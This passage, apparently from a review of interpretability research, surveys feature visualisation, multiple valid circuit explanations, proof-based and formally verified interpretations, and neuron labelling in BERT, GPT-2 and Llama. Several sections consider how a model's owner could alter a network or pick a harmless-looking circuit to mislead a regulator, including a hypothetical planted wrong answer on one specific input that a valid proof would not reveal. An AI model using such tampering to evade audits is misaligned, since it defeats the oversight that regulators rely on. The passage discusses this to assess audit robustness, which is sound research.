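Suppose that a fur unit has an activation of 0 for photographs without fur, 1 for those with some fur and 3 for those full of fur. The formula changes the mix as follows:

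| Photograph | Activation | Natural share (β = 0) | Share with β = 1 | Share with β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fur | 0 | 90% | 66.9% | 16.1% |
| Some fur | 1 | 9% | 18.2% | 11.9% |
| Full of fur | 3 | 1% | 14.9% | 72.0% |

Activation maximisation would show only the last row. Most photographs in a sample with β = 2 are also full of fur, but some have less. Zhou and colleagues draw such samples with a diffusion model, an image generator that starts from noise and removes it step by step. At each step, they also nudge the image towards a higher activation. This only approximates the formula, because the exact correction is too hard to compute.

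One of their examples shows why the range matters. A feature in DINOv3, a recent vision model, looks like a tennis-ball detector at its highest activations. At lower activations, the images mostly show green surfaces with lines, like a tennis court, and often no ball. Someone who looked only at the images with the highest activations would miss the feature's response to courts.

### Neurons and autoencoder features

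Zhou and colleagues also trained a transcoder, a variant of the sparse autoencoder, and used their method to compare its features with neurons. They picked 100 neurons and 100 features at random from DINOv3 and generated four images for each. GPT-5.4, a language model that can read images, then rated from 1 to 4 how clearly each set of images shared a concept. A rating above 2.5 counted as a success.

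| What the images explain | Average rating | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 neurons | 2.24 | 28% |
| 100 sparse-autoencoder features | 2.90 | 74% |

This fits the view that many neurons are polysemantic and that autoencoders separate their meanings. But the result comes from a small pilot with a single automated rater. The ratings measure whether the images are clear, not whether they are accurate, so four clear images of a doughnut would count as a success for the altered feather unit.

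The 28% is also consistent with the 80% that people scored on earlier networks, where they chose between two photographs. That choice requires only a sense of which photograph looks more like the references, and people can often make it without being able to name what the unit detects. A high rating here requires a concept that all four images plainly share.

In a separate study, four people and two AI models rated images for 100 autoencoder features without knowing which method had produced each image. The alternatives were MACO, a form of activation maximisation, and DiffExplainer, which searches for a text prompt that leads an image generator to produce images that activate the feature.

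| Rater | MACO | DiffExplainer | EnergyDPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 2.77 | 1.77 | 2.90 |
| Person 2 | 1.97 | 1.85 | 2.31 |
| Person 3 | 1.02 | 2.24 | 3.57 |
| Person 4 | 2.31 | 1.31 | 2.73 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.09 | 2.14 | 2.90 |
| Gemini | 2.57 | 1.90 | 3.09 |

All six raters preferred EnergyDPS, but by very different margins. The first rater saw little difference between it and MACO, while the third saw a very large one. The average human ratings that Zhou and colleagues highlight (1.92, 1.95 and 2.92) seem to leave out the fourth rater. Averaging all six gives 2.02, 1.79 and 2.88, which reverses the order of the two older methods but still ranks EnergyDPS first.

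A more serious gap is that the raters didn't score top-activating photographs, so the new study doesn't show whether EnergyDPS beats them. Borowski and colleagues had found that these photographs were the strongest baseline.

Realistic images can mislead because some of what they show comes from the generator. When Zhou and colleagues used a generator trained only on faces, image quality dropped noticeably. They also acknowledge that favoring natural images may hide unnatural patterns that influence the model. An inspector looking for a response to an artificial pattern might therefore do better with an older kind of synthetic image that isn't constrained to look like a photograph.

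### The case for feature visualisation

People given synthetic images from feature visualisation beat chance in the standard version of every one of these experiments. The method raises accuracy from about 50% to between 72% and 82%, so it clearly gives people some information. Geirhos and colleagues, who are among its strongest critics, also call it a useful tool for analysing hidden units.

Proponents of feature visualisation never said that it was enough by itself. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert wrote in 2017 that, used alone, it "will never give a completely satisfactory understanding", and described it as a building block to combine with other tools. The 2009 paper that introduced activation maximisation, as quoted by Geirhos and colleagues, suggested only that the pattern that most strongly activates a unit could be "a good first-order representation" of what the unit does.

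This is a good defence of studies that followed the advice, such as the work on curve detectors. A misleading picture there would have wasted some of the researchers' time but probably not led them to a false conclusion. The defence is weaker for labels based on a glance at the pictures. Adding a second kind of picture may not help much, either. In the experiment with covered photographs, people who saw both photographs and synthetic images did no better than people who saw only one kind.

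Labeling errors also compound when researchers link units into circuits. Nobody has measured how often labels taken from pictures are right, but suppose each label has an 80% chance of being right and the errors are independent. All ten labels in a ten-unit circuit would then be right only about 11% of the time, even if researchers read every weight correctly. Researchers can use the links to find a wrong label, but only if most of the labels around it are right.

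## Uniqueness and proof of circuit interpretations

Explaining a network by the connections between its units is most convincing when only one explanation fits. If several circuits pass the same tests, a model's owner can show a regulator whichever one looks most harmless. To find out how often more than one explanation fits, researchers have searched tiny networks for all of them. They have also tried to turn interpretations into mathematical proofs.

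### Many explanations of one small network

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data, under given assumptions, allow only one value for it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to interpretability in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asking whether a network's behaviour has only one explanation that meets the field's standards.

Researchers trained a network to compute XOR ("exclusive or"), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had only two hidden layers of three units each, so they could test every possible circuit in it.

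An even smaller network, built by hand, shows how explanations can multiply. It has inputs a and b and four hidden units:

u = ReLU(a − b), v = ReLU(b − a), s = ReLU(a + b), t = ReLU(a + b − 1)

The output is (u + v + s − 2t)/2, and anything above 0.25 counts as a 1.

| a | b | u | v | s | t | Output of u and v alone | Output of s and t alone | Full output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
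| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Units u and v compute "a without b, or b without a", while s and t compute "a or b, but not both". Either pair gives the right answers if we delete the other. Any set of three units that includes t also works, as do all four together, so six of the 15 possible selections of hidden units are working circuits.

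A single circuit can also have several interpretations. Unit s takes the values 0, 1 and 2. It computes OR if we count it as "on" above 0.5, and AND if we count it as "on" above 1.5. Both interpretations fit the four-unit circuit, because u and v already determine the answer.

Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits in their trained network that each computed XOR perfectly. On average, each circuit had 535.8 consistent assignments of logic gates to its units, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

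They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and searching for units that might carry it out. This approach has a stricter test, in which researchers copy a unit's activation from one input into a run on another and check that the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The explanation "u or v" fails this test in the four-unit network. When a is 1 and b is 0, setting u to 0 should change the answer to 0, but s keeps the output at 0.5 and the answer stays 1.

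Even so, many explanations of the trained network passed. Méloux and colleagues tried two of the 56 logical formulas for XOR that a network of that depth could carry out. They found 159 perfect ways to match these formulas to units, including some for each formula.

As the width of the hidden layers rose from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the search that began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the search that began with algorithms. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and preferring the simplest explanation didn't narrow the choice to one either.

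These counts probably exaggerate the problem for networks with harder tasks. XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from some added noise, so a circuit has few answers to get right, whereas the modular addition network had 12,769 possible inputs. Consistent with this, Méloux and colleagues found fewer explanations when they trained a network on several logical functions at once, though the decline levelled off after four. Many of the 85 circuits may also be overlapping parts of one redundant mechanism. In the four-unit network, a complete explanation would mention both pairs, and a test that required completeness would reject either pair alone.

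The problem persisted in a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

Whether this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues point out that someone who only wants to predict or control a network may be satisfied with any explanation that lets them do so. Either pair of units is enough to predict the four-unit network's answers. But someone who deletes u and v to stop the network from computing XOR will fail, because s and t still compute it.

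### Two accounts of networks that combine rearrangements

Researchers have also disagreed about real interpretations of the same kind of network. These networks learn to combine members of a mathematical group, a set in which combining any two members gives a member of the set and every member has an inverse that undoes it. The numbers on a clock form a group under addition. Another group, S5, consists of the 120 ways to rearrange five objects, and combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) trains a network on 40% of the 14,400 possible pairs of rearrangements and tests it on the other 8,640.

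Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, argued that the networks multiply matrices. A matrix, or grid of numbers, can represent each rearrangement, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined rearrangement. On this account, the network looks up the matrices for a and b and multiplies them. It then scores each possible answer c by adding up the diagonal of the matrix for abc⁻¹, which means undoing c, then doing b, then doing a. The sum is largest when c is the right answer, because then every object ends up where it started. The rotations in the modular addition network are a special case of this algorithm.

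A group has several basic representations, or families of matrices. In the main network that Chughtai and colleagues studied, two representations explained 84.8% of the variation in the scores, and keeping only those two lowered the loss by 70%. The input weights used only 17 of the 120 available dimensions, exactly as many as the two representations need.

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained the same kind of network but concluded that it used a different algorithm. They found that nearly every unit dealt with sets of rearrangements called cosets. For example, one coset contains every rearrangement that moves object 1 to position 5.

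A unit can test for this coset by comparing two positions. Suppose b, applied first, moves object 1 to position k, and a moves whatever is in position m to position 5. The combined rearrangement moves object 1 to position 5 only if k and m are the same. In an example from the paper, each of the five positions has one of the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. The unit subtracts the value for k from the value for m. The result is zero only when the positions match, so if the unit fires, object 1 has not ended up in position 5. ReLU turns negative results into zero, so another unit subtracts in the opposite order. With enough such units, the network can rule out every wrong answer.

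Stander and colleagues tested this account by altering 128 networks trained on S5. They replaced ReLU with the absolute value, which lets one unit compute what would otherwise take two. Accuracy stayed at 100%, and the loss fell from about two millionths to less than a trillionth. The matrix account gives no reason to expect this improvement. Reversing the sign of one input's contribution reduced accuracy to 0%, but reversing both did no harm. They found no evidence of matrix multiplication, except for the simplest representation, which uses +1 for even rearrangements and −1 for odd ones.

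The two accounts were hard to separate because they predict much the same scores. If the right answer and another answer c put three of the five objects in the same positions, they share three cosets of the kind just described. For the larger of the two representations that Chughtai and colleagues found, the diagonal sum is always one less than the number of matching objects, so here it is 2. Counting cosets and adding up diagonals therefore rank the answers identically. Stander and colleagues prove a more general link and argue that it explains why the scores look as if the network had multiplied matrices.

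### Turning an interpretation into a proof

A good fit to the scores could not settle this disagreement. A stricter test is whether an interpretation helps someone prove how accurate the network is. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) developed this test on 151 small transformers. Each network reads four numbers from 0 to 63 and must output the largest.

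The networks have one attention layer and no fully connected layer. Gross and colleagues found that the networks attend more to larger numbers and copy the number they attend to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4. If the inputs are 5, 6, 7 and 8, the 8 gets about 71% of the attention, which is usually enough to make it the answer.

One can prove the accuracy of such a network without understanding it, by running it on all 16.8 million possible inputs. Gross and colleagues wanted shorter proofs. Each of their proofs combines a computer program that calculates a number from the network's weights with a mathematical argument that, whatever the weights are, this number is never higher than the true accuracy. Wherever the interpretation leaves something unexplained, the program uses the worst case.

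Even a rough understanding of the network saves a lot of checking. Attention takes a weighted average, so a mixture of smaller numbers can't disrupt the network's output more than the most disruptive of them would alone. The program therefore needs to check only inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last, and one other. Knowing that attention depends mainly on a number's size allows further shortcuts.

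| Proof | Calculations needed | Accuracy proved, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | about 34 million | 95.31% |
| Also use the link between size and attention | about 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without a better way of combining worst cases | about 2 million | 34.9% |
| One of the shortest proofs | about 2 million | 28.3% |

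The drop from 70.2% to 34.9% shows how much is lost by assuming the worst about each part separately. Suppose one part of the network contributes y to a score and another contributes −y, where y is either 0 or 10. The total is always 0, but the lowest values of the two parts add up to −10. A proof can avoid much of this error by accounting for what the parts share.

Gross and colleagues compared 102 kinds of proof and found that those based on more understanding tended to be shorter. Proofs of about the same length gave better results on networks that fitted the interpretation more closely. For one group of proofs, this fit explained about 41% of the variation in the accuracy proved. These results are suggestive, but they come from one simple task.

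The method can grade interpretations that researchers found in other ways, and *Evaluating Explanations* describes it as a test of both accuracy and simplicity.

 A vague interpretation forces the program to assume the worst more often, so precise ones allow tighter bounds, as *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) points out.

### Using proofs to test the rival accounts

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) applied this test to the dispute over S5 in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*. Their program uses an interpretation to build an idealised network, then calculates how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones. If the right answer leads by 3 in the idealised network and the differences can shrink that lead by at most 2, the real network must also be right. If they can shrink it by 4, the proof can't count that input as correct.

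Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks, all almost perfectly accurate. The proof based on cosets gave a lower bound of 0% on the accuracy of each one. The matrix account didn't give a useful bound either, because it leaves out how the ReLU units carry out the multiplication.

The coset account also doesn't specify how far from zero a unit's total must be when two positions differ, only that it must be zero when they match. If two positions had the values 4 and 3.99, the unit would barely distinguish them, and the network's accuracy depends on how such values are chosen.

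Wu and colleagues found more structure in the weights. Every rearrangement of five objects corresponds to a rearrangement of five evenly spaced points in four-dimensional space. The networks learn such points, and a complete circuit has one unit for each of the 25 ordered pairs of points. Networks learn this four-dimensional representation much more often than another one because the rarer one needs at least ten points, and therefore at least 100 units.

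The proof based on this account guaranteed an average accuracy of 50.4% and took 0.75 seconds, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every input. The guarantee was near 100% for about half the networks and 0% for most of the rest. Wu and colleagues examined the failures and found that many of those networks departed from their account. Among the 55% of all networks with no such departure, the average guarantee was 91.7%.

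Proofs can therefore expose gaps that other tests miss. Wu and colleagues repeated the coset interventions on a network they knew the coset account could not describe, and the results pointed the same way as before, so passing those interventions was weak evidence for the account. A proof that gives a poor guarantee is also weak evidence against an account, though, because whoever wrote it may have assumed the worst case where that wasn't necessary.

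Both earlier groups were partly right, because the units use the basic representations and also respond to cosets. A unit does both exactly when its input weights have the structure that Wu and colleagues describe. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) examines the related question of whether training leads networks to learn the basic representations of any finite group.

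This supports a common reply to worries about uniqueness, that several true descriptions can coexist. Méloux and colleagues give an example from physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of mechanics describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. The reply also works for unit s in the four-unit network. "OR" and "AND" both simplify what s computes, which is a + b, and they no longer conflict once they are presented as simplifications. But a more exact description is usually longer, and in a large network it may be too long for anyone to understand.

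### Comparing networks without an interpretation

Writing out an interpretation precisely enough for a proof is a lot of work, even for a network with one hidden layer. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) try to tell whether two networks share an interpretation without writing that interpretation out. They treat two interpretations as equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other.

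Nobody can list all of those networks, so Sun and Toneva create a sample by changing parts of each network that lie outside its circuit, which shouldn't affect the interpretation. They then measure how well a linear formula converts one network's activations into another's. If networks A and B share an interpretation, A should be no more similar to its own variants than to B.

Suppose someone makes 20 such comparisons. If a network is closer to its own variant in all 20, the score is 0, and the interpretations appear to differ. If it is closer in 13, the score is 0.7, and if it is closer in 10, the score is 1.

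Sun and Toneva tested the method on networks that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10. They wrote six algorithms for this task, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 networks for each. Networks with the same algorithm scored high, while the average score was 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting. The method also separated two families of language models, GPT-2 and Pythia, on a task for which other researchers had already found different circuits. Average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them.

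This could allow researchers to interpret a small model and apply the result to a larger one. But they must already know which parts of each model lie outside the circuit, so mistakes in finding the circuit carry over. A regulator would also need a trusted model for comparison. Sun and Toneva did not test models altered to mislead.

In November 2026, Hu, Jiang and colleagues argued in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that the field lacks general rules for moving from experimental results to claims about mechanisms. They want researchers to separate questions that are easy to confuse. Information may be present in a layer without the network using it. An ablation may show that a part matters without showing what it does. Even when researchers know what each part does, they may not know how the parts depend on one another.

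Hu and colleagues take many of their examples from neuroscience. When researchers briefly silenced one side of a brain region that mice use to plan movements, its activity soon recovered, but it did not recover in time when they silenced both sides. Similarly, deleting one pair of units in the four-unit network leaves its answers unchanged, while deleting both pairs ruins them. Testing one part at a time would miss this kind of backup. The proposed rules help researchers see which question an experiment answers, but they don't specify how much evidence is enough.

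### Proving that a circuit matches its network

Gross and Wu used interpretations to prove something about a whole network. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad and colleagues instead prove that a circuit behaves like the network it came from. They connect the circuit and the full network to the same input, then use a verification program to check whether any input in a chosen region makes the two outputs differ by more than a set amount. The region is typically an image and every slightly altered version of it. If the program finds that no such input exists, the guarantee covers every input in the region.

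They compared this with an ordinary search, which checks only a sample of inputs:

| Images | Ordinary circuits that held up across the region | Average circuit size, ordinary and proved | Average time, ordinary and proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 46.5% | 16.5 and 19.2 | 0.23 seconds and 50 minutes |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 19.2% | 12.6 and 15.8 | 0.31 seconds and 10 minutes |
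| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 27.6% | 28.9 and 29.6 | 0.11 seconds and 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet (views from a taxiing aircraft) | 9.5% | 5.8 and 6.8 | 0.01 seconds and 3 minutes |

All of the proved circuits still agreed with the model on nearby images, and they were only slightly larger than the ordinary circuits. The low figures for ordinary circuits suggest that agreement on a sample of images is weak evidence of agreement on nearby images.

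A second kind of guarantee concerns the values that replace the deleted parts, since the choice of values can distort a circuit's score. Hadad and colleagues prove that the circuit's output stays close to the network's for every combination of values the deleted parts could take across the chosen region. Circuits checked only with zeros or averages met this standard 33% to 63% of the time.

The third kind concerns size. Hadad and colleagues illustrate it with a network of six parts that computes x₂ from two inputs, x₁ and x₂. The network combines the parts' outputs using XOR, so two identical outputs cancel out. One part computes x₂, two compute x₁, two compute x₁ XOR x₂, and the last is always 0. The part that computes x₂ is a complete circuit by itself. A part that computes x₁ and one that computes x₁ XOR x₂ also give x₂ when combined, and neither can be removed. There are four such pairs,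 so the network has five circuits from which nothing can be removed. Proving that a circuit has no unnecessary parts therefore doesn't prove that it is the only such circuit.

These guarantees also don't cover what the parts mean. A verifier can establish that 19 channels reproduce a network's output, but someone still has to work out what the channels detect.

The certificates of Anani and colleagues, which cover changes to the data, are much cheaper because they need no verification program. Repeating the circuit search 1,000 times took only about 2.4 times as long as running it once, since the runs can share most of their calculations. The number of changed examples that a certificate covers is

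r = log(1.5 − τ) / log(p), rounded down

where p is the chance of leaving out each example in a run, and τ is the share of runs that must agree. The settings described earlier give r = 1, while leaving out 99% of the examples instead of 60% gives r = 59. If each run uses very few examples, a handful of changes will rarely affect it. But the original dataset must then be large enough for a search on 1% of it to work. Anani and colleagues applied the method to GPT-2 Small as well as to image classifiers.

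### Proofs about someone else's network

A proof about a network's weights is valid regardless of who trained the network or what they intended. Gross and colleagues' argument covers every possible set of weights, including weights an owner has altered to mislead. Their program doesn't use feature visualisations, so manipulated ones can't affect it.

Wu and colleagues require their program to give a valid guarantee whatever interpretation it receives, so the owner could even supply the interpretation. A false interpretation may lead to a guarantee of 0%, but never to one higher than the true accuracy. The regulator needs only the weights of the network that the company will actually use, and doesn't need the original network or have to trust the owner.

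This is the best support so far for the idea that interpretations based on links can be robust. However, the support depends on the proof, and the experiments with altered circuits showed that circuits without a proof can still mislead.

A valid guarantee may also be too weak to reveal tampering. Suppose an owner alters one of the networks that find the largest of four numbers so that it gives a wrong answer whenever the first number is 17 and the second is 42. This affects one input in 4,096, or about 0.02%. A proof that the network is at least 95.31% accurate would still be correct, because it leaves about 790,000 inputs unaccounted for. The regulator could run all of those inputs on such a small network, but an image classifier would have far too many to run.

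The regulator must also state exactly what to prove. Gross and colleagues note that other performance measures can replace accuracy if someone can define them formally. A proof that a classifier treats two groups equally would need a precise definition of which images it covers and which group each image belongs to. Nobody has such a definition for all the photographs a classifier might receive.

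The other obstacle is the amount of computation required. Gross and colleagues used lists of four numbers because that was the longest length at which they could still check their results by trying every input. Their shorter proofs don't require this, but small unexplained errors add up. If each layer of a network could increase an error by 10%, the error could grow more than 17-fold over 30 layers. In practice, many of the errors would probably cancel out, but researchers can't assume this in a proof without justification. When Gross and colleagues simplified several sets of weights one after another, the worst-case error became so large that the proof guaranteed almost nothing. They suggest that researchers may have to settle for estimates of what typically happens.

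Formal verification of circuits has a similar limit. Producing a single CIFAR-10 circuit with the guarantee about deleted parts took about 90 minutes on average, compared with a fraction of a second for an ordinary search. Hadad and colleagues expect verification programs to improve, but acknowledge that current ones can't yet handle state-of-the-art models well.

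## Evidence from neurons in language models

The experiments that altered feature visualisations used image classifiers, but much interpretability research now studies language models, which read text as tokens (words or pieces of words). Researchers label a neuron by looking for a common theme in the text that activates it most. This top-activating text serves the same purpose as top-activating images and can mislead in some of the same ways.

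### One neuron, several apparent meanings

BERT, a language model from 2018, can summarise a sentence as 768 numbers. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) treated each number as a neuron. They ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through the model and read the ten sentences in each collection that gave a neuron its highest values.

The sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 had a different theme in each of three text sources, though the model was the same, and each theme was convincing by itself. Among questions from the website Quora, the top sentences asked about the meaning of songs. In one set of Wikipedia passages, they began with dates and mostly described historical events. In novels, they described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

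To check that they weren't imagining the themes, the researchers had two people judge each set of ten sentences without knowing whether the set was top-activating or random. They also tested random directions, arbitrary weighted combinations of the 768 numbers.

| How the ten sentences were chosen | Sets judged | Both people found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Highest values of a neuron | 25 | 80% |
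| Highest values of a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| At random | 29 | 14% |

The patterns were real, but they depended on the collection. Bolukbasi and colleagues counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron. That average probably rests on few neurons, because the 25 sets are spread over four collections, and judging a neuron on all of them takes four sets.

To see how this can happen, suppose that BERT summarises each sentence as only two numbers, and the neuron is the first. Among the Quora questions, the sentences with the highest values are about songs and cluster near (0.8, 0.9). Among the Wikipedia passages, they are about dates and cluster near (0.8, −0.9). The neuron has the same value for both clusters, and only the second number separates them. Someone who reads the top sentences mistakes the theme of a cluster for the meaning of the neuron.

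The real data fit this account. A simple classifier could identify which collection a sentence came from using the 768 numbers, and sentences with similar meanings lay close together.

Some neurons had a meaning that carried over from one collection of sentences to another. Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted sentences into five groups by a neuron's value and checked whether a given word became steadily more or less common from group to group. Within a single collection, this was true of 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. It was true in all four collections for only 1.9% of pairs, though chance would produce almost none. Looking at the ten sentences with the highest values is a poor way to find these more general meanings, because a sentence usually has several things in common with its neighbours.

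Yan and colleagues proved guarantees for neuron labels, but these cover only inputs like those in the sample, so they would not prevent this illusion. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets.

However, BERT's 768 numbers summarise the output of a whole layer, so they are not units in the usual sense, and random directions produced just as many patterns. Neurons inside a layer may be more consistent. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that this is likely for neurons that promote one specific next token, because their effect should be the same in any context. Its examples also came from a dataset that combines many kinds of text, but it acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its highest activations in only one kind.

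### Explanations written by a language model

Language models have too many neurons for people to label by hand. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons in the much smaller GPT-2 XL.

The method first gives GPT-4 excerpts that strongly activate a neuron, and GPT-4 writes a short explanation of the neuron. A simulator, also GPT-4, then predicts the neuron's activation on each token of other text from the explanation alone. The explanation's score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations, so perfect predictions score 1.

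OpenAI's announcement "Language models can explain neurons in language models" reports that more than 1,000 explanations scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly. Scores were worse in larger models, possibly because later layers are harder to explain.

*Automated Interpretability*, a set of seminar notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), gives more of the results. Neurons in layer 10 scored 0.147 on average, even though half of the excerpts used to test each neuron strongly activated it. Bills and colleagues then searched the same layer for directions that were easy to explain, by repeatedly writing an explanation and adjusting the direction to fit it. These directions scored 0.718 on average. The comparison favours directions because the search optimised their score, but the gap also fits the view that many single neurons are polysemantic.

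The researchers also tried a score based on the neuron's effect on the model's output. They replaced the neuron's activations with the simulator's predictions and measured how much the output changed, then compared that with the change from using the neuron's average activation. If the first change is 0.02 and the second is 0.10, the score is 1 − 0.02/0.10 = 0.8. This score takes much more computation than the correlation, so they mostly used the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

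OpenAI acknowledges that the explanations describe correlations, so even a high-scoring one could do very badly on unfamiliar text. The explanations also don't describe what a neuron is for. A neuron that fires on full stops might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might count sentences.

### False and missed cases

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested 300 of the roughly 1,700 explanations that had scored at least 0.8. An explanation can fail by covering text that doesn't activate the neuron or by missing text that does.

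To find false cases, they had another model, GPT-3.5, list 20 words or phrases that fitted the explanation and put each into a sentence. To find missed cases, they searched a large body of text for things that activated the neuron, and asked GPT-3.5 whether each one fitted the explanation. They checked the resulting sentences by hand and removed the bad ones.

On average, a neuron fired on 64% of the text that fitted its explanation, and the explanation covered 50% of the text on which the neuron fired. One neuron labelled "days of the week" did not fire on "Thursday" in a test sentence, but fired in a sentence about Philadelphia.

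These were among the best 0.6% of explanations, so most of the others are presumably worse. But the test may be somewhat harsh because it counts any activation above zero as firing. If a neuron responds strongly to days and very weakly to many other things, the explanation "days" would score badly.

Huang and colleagues show how a wrong explanation can get a perfect score from GPT-4. Suppose that a neuron fires only on "2000", and the explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". Scoring used five excerpts that strongly activated the neuron and five random ones. If one excerpt in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random ones does is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%, so the mistake would go undetected about 99.5% of the time. An image label such as "animal" for a unit that responds only to pets can go undetected for the same reason.

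Vague wording makes the explanations harder to test. More than 30% of them contain the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items", where the related items could be pizza toppings or all Italian food. Huang and colleagues suggest that explanations might be better written in a programming language.

### Whether the labelled neurons affect the output

The same study tested whether the model uses the labelled neurons for the concepts in their labels. For example, a model might correctly complete "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If certain neurons represent the year in the prompt, giving them the activations they have for "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001.

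Huang and colleagues ran tests of this kind for numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations. They selected neurons by the score of a relevant explanation, by how closely their activations tracked the concept in the test sentences, or at random. Neurons selected by their explanations changed the answer about as often as random ones, except on tasks with numbers, where they did somewhat better. Neurons selected by their activations did much better on every task. In the first layer, the 20% that tracked the concept most closely accounted for 80% of the effect.

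This is a harder test than the one Bills and colleagues set themselves, because the explanations were never meant to describe effects on the output. The model might also have backups, like the four-unit network that keeps working when one pair of units is removed. But backups don't explain why equally large groups of neurons chosen by their activations worked better, so the explanations were evidently a poor guide to which neurons mattered.

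Huang and colleagues found no task on which changing a single neuron changed the answer in the expected way. They concluded that individual neurons are probably not the best unit of analysis.

### Tracing circuits through neurons

Many researchers reached the same conclusion and turned to sparse autoencoders. In January 2026, Arora and colleagues at the research organisation Transluce argued that these researchers had given up on neurons too soon. Their main test used Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, and a task in which the verb must agree with the subject. After "The parents", for example, the model should prefer "are" to "is".

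They gave each neuron a score for its influence on this preference, kept the highest-scoring ones, and replaced the activations of all the others with averages. They measured the preference as the score for the right verb minus the score for the wrong one, and calculated:

faithfulness = (circuit − empty) / (full − empty)

Here "full" is the preference of the intact model, "circuit" is the preference when only the circuit works normally, and "empty" is the preference when every neuron has its average activation. If these are 5, 4.6 and 1, faithfulness is (4.6 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.9. Arora and colleagues also measured completeness, by removing the circuit, leaving everything else working, and applying the same formula. If the preference then falls to 1.4, completeness is 0.1, so the rest of the model produces little of the behaviour. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness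 of 0.

Neurons looked much better than before partly because Arora and colleagues used the activations of the neurons themselves, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Earlier studies had mostly used the output of a layer, where each number mixes many neurons. This mixing may help explain why BERT's output numbers were no more meaningful than random directions.

The other change was a better way of scoring influence, called RelP. The neurons in Llama use a smoother version of ReLU, which multiplies their total input x by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on x. If inputs of 3 and −1 give a total of 2, that number is 0.88 and the result is 1.76. RelP treats the 0.88 as a constant, so the step becomes ordinary multiplication and the inputs contribute 2.64 and −0.88, which add up to exactly 1.76. Since the 0.88 is correct only for this total, RelP explains one model input at a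 time, but the researchers tested the finished circuits on the original model.

About 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores on sentences that the researchers had not used to find the circuit. Circuits of the same size built from autoencoder features did no better, and an autoencoder only approximates the model, whereas neurons are part of it.

The connections between neurons were much less sparse. When Arora and colleagues started with the top 1,000 neurons and removed connections instead, they needed to keep about 100,000 connections for faithfulness above 80%. That is too many for anyone to read, which matters for any claim based on links between neurons. A good faithfulness score also doesn't mean that a circuit is the only one that would pass, as the studies of XOR networks showed.

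### Neurons for Texas

To see whether such circuits make sense to people, Arora and colleagues asked a chat version of Llama to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model has to get from Dallas to Texas, and then from Texas to Austin. Their method found 257 influential neurons. They picked 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as neurons for Texas and neurons for saying a capital.

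Multiplying a group's activations by a chosen factor between −4 and 4 changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups, in ways that fitted their labels. Suppressing the Texas group, for instance, made the model name the capital of a different state. The exception was the group for the concept of a state.

In most of a set of 50 similar questions, changing the activation of one neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas". The neuron's automatically generated description was about the word "is" in sentences on state capitals. Huang and colleagues had found no single neuron with such a consistent effect in GPT-2 XL. The studies used different models and tasks, but how they chose neurons probably also matters, because Arora and colleagues chose them by their influence on the output and looked at the descriptions afterwards.

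The researchers chose the 23 neurons in the six groups because their descriptions made sense, and left out 234 other influential neurons. Some labels were only roughly right. For example, the description of one neuron in the Dallas group mentioned mainly Houston. The labels came from an improved version of the method of Bills and colleagues, so they still depended on what activates each neuron. But the experiments changed the activations directly, so their results don't depend on the labels.

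Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. They report that their follow-up work, an automated system that groups and describes the neurons, solves much of this problem.

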